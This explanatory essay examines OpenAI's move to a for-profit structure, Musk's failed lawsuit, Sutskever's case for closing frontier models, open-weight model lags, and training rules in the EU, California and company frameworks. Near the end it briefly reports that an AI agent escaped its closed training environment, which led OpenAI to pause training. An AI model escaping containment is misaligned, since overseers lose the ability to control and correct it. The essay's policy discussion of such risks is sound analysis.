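A tax filing shows that at the end of 2025 the Foundation held about $140.2 billion in equity and rights to another $26.8 billion in shares, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). If those rights are the warrant, they raised the Foundation's holding to the equivalent of about 31% of the company, still far below half. Its holdings made the Foundation, which had begun 2025 with about $14 million, the largest charity in the United States by estimated assets.

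#### What the Foundation controls

The Foundation appoints the company's directors and can replace them at any time. Its Safety and Security Committee can also stop the release of a model. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities, did much to secure these powers, obtaining 20 concessions before they agreed not to object. OpenAI's first proposal, in December 2024, would have left the nonprofit with no more control than any minority shareholder.

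Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by a former OpenAI employee and several public-interest advocates, calls the result substantially better than that proposal but worse than the old structure. The mission used to come first in every decision, but the company's directors must now put it first only on safety and security. On other matters, such as lobbying governments, they may weigh it against profit. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology used to exclude AGI, so the nonprofit could keep it off the market. The 2025 terms gave Microsoft access until 2032 to any AGI that OpenAI built.

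The critics also worried about who would use the remaining powers. At first, all but one of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, so they were largely supervising themselves. A second director was due to leave the company's board within a year. The warrant creates another conflict, because it rewards the Foundation for rapid growth while its committee is supposed to delay unsafe models. OpenAI maintains that its structure gives the mission stronger representation than any other company in the industry does. That may be true, but the critics were comparing OpenAI with its own past.

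The Foundation's power over the board comes from a special Class N share rather than its 26% stake. Aguilar and Bracy (2026) point out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the Foundation could therefore sell its whole stake and still appoint the directors, which they consider a risk that investors should know about. The stake still gives some protection, because shareholders can also dismiss directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. While the Foundation holds 26% of the votes, dismissing a director it supports would require the votes of about nine tenths of the other shares. If it sold its stake, two thirds of the shares would be enough.

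OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June 2026, according to Wheatley's *OpenAI confidentially files its IPO paperwork* (2026). The ownership figures on its website still date from the closing of the recapitalization, so they don't account for any dilution since. OpenAI and Microsoft renegotiated their contract again in April 2026, which allowed OpenAI to form partnerships with Amazon and Google. Microsoft's profits from its shares are no longer capped, but the two companies reportedly agreed to limit the total revenue that OpenAI will share with Microsoft to $38 billion, according to Reuters' *OpenAI, Microsoft agree to cap revenue sharing at $38 billion* (2026).

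### Musk's lawsuit

Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018 and sued in 2024, accusing the company and its leaders of abandoning the nonprofit to enrich themselves. He wanted OpenAI and Microsoft to pay the nonprofit $150 billion, and he wanted Altman and Brockman removed. According to PBS, OpenAI's lawyers replied that nobody had promised the company would remain a nonprofit forever.

In testimony on 11 May 2026, Sutskever repeated the argument he had made at Stanford. WIRED reports that he told the court a computer on the scale of the human brain would cost "a lot of dollars". Donations had brought in a reasonable amount, but OpenAI's leaders agreed that they needed a for-profit company. When the judge asked what more computing had done for OpenAI, Sutskever compared it to the difference between an ant and a cat. "If there's no funding, there is no big computer," he said. He also supported OpenAI's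 claim that Musk had not negotiated any special promises in return for his donations.

Sutskever had a large personal interest in the outcome. His stake in OpenAI was worth about $7 billion, up from about $5 billion in November 2025, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). But some of his testimony helped Musk, which the stake can't explain. He said he had spent about a year collecting evidence of Altman's dishonesty, and that Altman's conduct was not conducive to creating safe AGI.

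The jury rejected Musk's claims a week later because he had filed them too late. The American Bazaar reports that the cut-off dates for the three claims fell between August 2021 and August 2022. OpenAI had announced its capped-profit company in March 2019. According to The Decoder (2026), the jurors answered only the questions about timing, so they never decided whether OpenAI's leaders had wronged the charity. The judge accepted the verdict, saying that substantial evidence supported it.

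Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The court appears not to have ruled by early December 2026. Law professor Shubha Ghosh said appeals on this point are very rare because the time limit is usually a clear rule, according to Syracuse University College of Law's *He Took Too Long*. Aguilar and Bracy wrote in July that California's attorney general was separately investigating OpenAI.

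## Open models, closed models and rules for training

Belani had also asked why a company founded to share its work had stopped sharing it. Sutskever answered this before he discussed money. He used the term "open source", but the dispute is mainly about open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify.

### The capability threshold

In the Stanford eCorner transcript, Sutskever argued as follows:

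1. If only a few companies control a very powerful technology, they hold too much power. Open release prevents this.
2. AI will keep getting more capable until it is "unbelievably powerful".
3. At some point a user could tell a model to create a biological research lab, and it would do the paperwork, hire the technicians and run the experiments on its own.
4. It would be irresponsible to give everyone a model like that.
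5. Open release is therefore good while models are weak, and wrong above some level of capability.

Sutskever offered the laboratory as an example of power and didn't say what harm it would do. The obvious worry is that someone would use it to make a biological weapon. A model could help with that long before it could run a laboratory, because a person who already has a laboratory may need only advice on the difficult steps. Releasing a model that could run a laboratory would clearly be wrong, but releasing a much less capable one may be wrong too.

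Sutskever accepted that people could debate where the line should be, but he didn't name a level or say who should set it. A month earlier, Jess Whittlestone, head of AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, had said that individual companies shouldn't make these decisions, according to Vincent's Verge article, *OpenAI co-founder on company’s past approach to openly sharing research*. She wanted independent third parties to examine a model's risks and whether releasing it made sense. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence*, Sutskever, Altman and Brockman proposed in May 2023 to leave models below a significant "capability threshold" unregulated and let the public decide democratically on the limits of stronger systems. They still didn't say where the threshold was.

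The best reason for caution is that nobody can recall an open-weight model once it is released, whereas a company that keeps a model closed by mistake can still release it later. In 2019, OpenAI held back the largest version of GPT-2 for about nine months because it feared misuse, then published it after finding no strong evidence of any. Users can also retrain an open-weight model to remove its safeguards, so the developer has to judge what other people could turn the model into.

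Closed models can leak, as Meta's LLaMA did shortly before GPT-4 came out. Keeping a model closed therefore protects the public only as long as the company can guard the model's files, which many criminals and governments would like to have.

A more basic difficulty is that Sutskever's reason for openness is strongest where he wanted openness to end, because a more capable model gives more power to the company that controls it. He needed some other check on the companies. The capped-profit structure limited what investors could take, and regulation could limit what the companies did, but at Stanford he didn't present either as an answer to this problem. OpenAI still says in *Built for broad benefit* that it doesn't want power "concentrated among a few companies, governments, or individuals". In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), Altman and Brockman credit competition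 with helping to prevent this. Competition between a handful of closed companies gives customers a choice, but it leaves all the strongest models with those companies.

### Why OpenAI closed its models

Belani asked whether safety had driven the decision, or whether OpenAI had needed Microsoft's money. Sutskever replied that the models weren't yet capable enough for safety to be the reason. "Right now, it is indeed the competitive phase," he said. He added that safety would become the obvious reason later.

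He had been thinking about this since OpenAI's first weeks. In January 2016 he wrote to Musk and his other co-founders about an article on a "hard takeoff", in which an AI rapidly becomes far more capable. He argued that if a safe AI was harder to build than an unsafe one, publishing everything would help someone unscrupulous with a lot of hardware to build the unsafe one, so it would make sense to become less open as AI got closer. He wrote that the "open" in OpenAI meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". Musk answered "Yup". OpenAI (2024) published the exchange in response to Musk's lawsuit.

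The main text of OpenAI's post quoted only part of the sentence. In the full email, reproduced at the end, Sutskever added that sharing everything was the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term "for recruitment purposes", as VentureBeat reported in *5 revealing details from OpenAI's emails with Elon Musk*. OpenAI's founders had just publicly said they would freely collaborate with others. Sutskever may well have believed in collaboration too, but in private he treated openness as temporary and valued it partly because it attracted researchers.

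OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gave two reasons for secrecy, "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". It withheld the model's size, its hardware, the computing power used and how its training data was constructed. The day after its release, Sutskever told The Verge that safety was "not yet as salient" a reason as competition. He said GPT-4 had taken nearly all of OpenAI a very long time to develop, and many companies wanted to do the same. His answer at Stanford was consistent with this, and he deserves credit for not citing safety, the more flattering reason.

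When The Verge asked Sutskever why OpenAI had changed its approach, he said, "Flat out, we were wrong." That answer is hard to reconcile with the email, in which he had expected the change from the start. He also predicted that within a few years it would be "completely obvious to everyone" that open-sourcing AI was unwise.

Vincent raised another possible motive, that publishing the training data might expose OpenAI to copyright claims. Sutskever replied that training data was technology, and that OpenAI kept it secret for much the same reason as the number of parameters. He didn't answer when asked whether OpenAI could rule out pirated material.

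### Access without the parameters

Near the end of the session, Belani passed on researchers' requests to use the models without safeguards, to know how OpenAI had trained them, and to have the parameters. Sutskever suggested a compromise in which researchers study a model through OpenAI's service. He said the networks' behaviour was so wide-ranging and complicated that studying that behaviour alone could be extremely interesting, and that many academic labs were already doing so through OpenAI's access program.

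This is enough to find out whether a model gives false answers, helps with dangerous requests or treats groups of people differently, but not to look inside the network, as the Othello researchers did when they altered their model's internal activity, or to test how easily retraining removes its safeguards. The company can also change or withdraw the model, after which nobody outside the company can repeat the experiment.

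Access of this kind also doesn't reveal the training data. Ben Schmidt of Nomic AI told The Verge that he wouldn't trust a self-driving car trained without experience of snow, and that users of GPT-4 couldn't find out where its gaps were. Sutskever conceded that the argument for openness had merit here, because "if more people would study those models, we would learn more about them".

But releasing the parameters doesn't fully solve Schmidt's problem either. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of sixteen notable open releases came with the training data information that the standard definition of open-source AI requires.

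### Open release since 2023

The best argument for open-weight models is that people can own them. A company that offers a model only as a service can raise the price, change the model's behaviour or refuse a customer. Mozilla cites a Māori broadcaster that builds speech models for a language with almost no commercial market, and East African farmers who diagnose cassava disease on a phone with no signal. With an open-weight model, researchers can also check a developer's claims themselves, and defenders can search private computer systems for weaknesses without sending their code to another company.

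Sutskever could accept nearly all of this. A model small enough to run on a phone is far below the level he had in mind, and he called open release "a great thing" for weaker models. The disagreement is about models close to the frontier, where supporters of openness can argue that a few companies would otherwise control the most important technology in the world. Sutskever would reply that giving everyone a dangerous tool spreads the danger along with the power. That reply is convincing for a model that can help an amateur cause mass deaths, because defending against a new disease takes much longer than attacking with one. It is less convincing for software, because owners can use the same model to find and fix the weaknesses that attackers look for.

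OpenAI returned to open release after Sutskever left, partly because of competition, which had been its main reason for keeping GPT-4 closed. In January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong open-weight model, Altman said OpenAI was "on the wrong side of history" on openness, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025). On 5 August 2025 the company released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2.

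Before the release, OpenAI's researchers retrained the larger model to be as good as possible at biology and hacking, as an attacker might. They concluded that it still did not reach the company's "High" capability level. This is close to what Sutskever's argument would require, with a stated threshold and a test of what users could turn the model into, although OpenAI had set the threshold itself. Two days after the open release, the company released GPT-5, a stronger model, and kept it closed. The open release was therefore compatible with what Sutskever had told the students, but not with his prediction that everyone would soon reject the practice.

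By late 2026 the best open-weight models were only months behind the best closed ones that the public could use. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long open models took to match earlier frontier scores. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177 days. Mozilla estimated a lag of about 4.4 months from the length of the tasks that models can complete. It also found that this length was doubling every 5.5 months for closed models, so the lag corresponds to a ratio of

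2^(4.4 ÷ 5.5) ≈ 1.74

If an open model can do a task that takes a person seven hours, the best closed model can do one that takes about twelve. The lag is longer for hacking, at six to seven months, according to Barry's analysis for Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

These lags make a threshold less effective if only one company applies it. Suppose a closed model becomes so capable that releasing it openly would be irresponsible. If the lags stay the same, someone will be able to release an equally capable open model three to seven months later, and it takes only one developer anywhere in the world to do so. Software companies can use the delay to find and repair weaknesses, but it isn't the lasting protection that Sutskever described. That would require every capable developer to withhold such models, by agreement or by law. In the summer of 2026 Washington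 "debated a ban and declined it", according to Mozilla's chief technology officer.

Some harm from open models is already visible. On 24 November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers combined agent software designed for testing an organisation's own defences with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The resellers sell unauthorised access to models that run on a company's service, so attackers can misuse closed models too, although the company can look for the resellers' accounts and shut them down.

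The agency also said that none of the weaknesses were new, that the tools gave the typical attacker no new capability, and that ordinary good practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. But the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent. That is a real drawback of open release, though far less serious than the autonomous laboratory. It suggests that harm may increase gradually, in which case no single level of capability will make the danger obvious to everyone.

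### The pause letter and "sensible" progress

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, published the open letter on 22 March 2023. The letter called on all laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories wouldn't. This was narrower than the halt to AI that Belani described. The letter also called for shared safety protocols, audited by independent experts.

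Sutskever neither supported nor rejected the pause. He said that AI would become extremely powerful and that "sensible government regulations" would be needed, but he didn't want to speak of slowing progress down. He wanted progress to be "sensible", and he mentioned four things that this would involve:

- clear rules about training more powerful networks;
- careful evaluation of what networks can do today;
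- predictions of what they will be able to do in a year, or by the time they finish training;
- verification or certification that the developer has taken the necessary steps.

If these were binding, they could stop a training run as a pause would. A developer that couldn't offer what Sutskever called "a credible story" would have to wait until it could. His scheme would make the delay depend on the evidence, whereas the letter chose a date for everyone. That is a better principle if someone can judge the evidence, but in April 2023 no government had a body able to do so. Belani had also asked about countries hostile to the West, and Sutskever said that relations between countries were outside his expertise. That leaves a large gap in his scheme, because several countries are developing the technology.

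#### Predicting a model before it exists

OpenAI had already tried the third element on GPT-4. Its researchers trained much smaller models in the same way and fitted a curve to their prediction errors:

L(C) = aC^b + c

Here L is the error and C is the computing power used for training, as a fraction of GPT-4's. The constant c is the part of the error that no amount of computing power removes. As an invented example, if the small models give a = 0.2, b = −0.1 and c = 1, the formula gives an error of 1.50 for a model trained with a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power, 1.40 for one with a thousandth, and 1.20 for GPT-4. OpenAI made its real prediction shortly after GPT-4's training run began, using models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power, and the prediction was very accurate.

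Prediction error is hard to translate into abilities, so the researchers also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve short programming problems. They registered these predictions before training ended, and most turned out well. They left out the 15 hardest problems. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* explains that very low success rates are difficult or impossible to estimate. A small model that fails all of a thousand attempts at a task gives little indication of when a larger one will succeed.

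Dangerous abilities are likely to be of this kind, because regulators most want to know about abilities that no earlier model had. The forecasts Sutskever wanted are therefore less reliable for the abilities that matter most. OpenAI wrote in the report that it hoped registering predictions before large training runs would become a common goal in the field.

#### What exists now

The European Union's AI Act (2024) comes closest to Sutskever's list. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 calculations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass that level, then evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect it from theft. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Act's timetable let the Commission impose fines from August 2026. Developers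 of open-weight models above the level have the same duties, but the Act doesn't ban the release of those models.

A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree, among other things, to estimate when their models will reach the next level of risk. The Commission can demand information and order changes, but there is no certification step, and a developer doesn't need the Commission's approval before training or releasing a model.

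California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies on public disclosure. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, and its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report on their risk assessments when they release a new model. The fine for a violation can reach $1 million, which is small for companies of this size. The law can't penalize a developer for making weak commitments, because each developer chooses its own thresholds.

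President Biden's October 2023 order required companies to tell the government about very large training runs and share their safety test results. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, and no federal statute appears to have replaced it by December 2026. A federal centre has tested models under voluntary agreements with their developers.

The companies' frameworks contain the most detailed thresholds. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets separate levels for biology, hacking and AI self-improvement. This is more practical than Sutskever's single scale because a model can be strong in one area and weak in another. The framework requires safeguards before release for models at the "High" level and during development for those at the "Critical" level. But it allows OpenAI to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards,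 so competition could still determine how much safety the company insists on.

| What Sutskever wanted | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | US federal law | Company frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules for training | Law: notification and risk reduction, but no permission needed | Law: the developer must follow its own framework | Absent | Voluntary |
| Evaluation | Law | Law: the developer chooses and publishes its approach | Voluntary testing | Voluntary |
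| Forecasts of ability | Voluntary, through the code of practice | Absent | Absent | Voluntary and uneven |
| Certification | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |

### Limits on superintelligence

On 30 November 2026 Altman and Brockman made a stronger proposal, for "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". A developer would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold, and the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved. OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped its closed training environment, and it said that the pause had put it at a real competitive disadvantage. Altman and Brockman therefore want shared rules, so that careful companies don't fall behind, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI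 can get*.

They suggest perplexity as the shared measure. Developers can predict it before a training run, as OpenAI did for GPT-4, so a limit could apply in advance. But it measures only text prediction, so a company could stay within the limit while making the model much more capable through reinforcement learning. The score also depends on the test text, so companies would have to agree on the same text and keep it out of their training data. Altman and Brockman say the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, which perplexity doesn't measure directly.

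The proposal sets no initial limit, names no one to check compliance and specifies no penalty. The Canadian education researcher Stephen Downes considered it a fancy way of saying there are no limits (Downes 2026, *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary with the same title as the proposal). That fairly describes what it would forbid today. The second principle would be a serious restriction if anyone enforced it, because the developer would have to prove that its safeguards were sufficient, whereas most current rules only require it to report on them.

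Anthropic acted alone on the same day. It postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build later ones, according to Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*. A company can make such commitments without anyone's agreement, but they bind only that company. A limit on superintelligence would also have to bind the developers of open-weight models, who are now a few months behind and could exceed the limit by releasing a model that nobody can withdraw.
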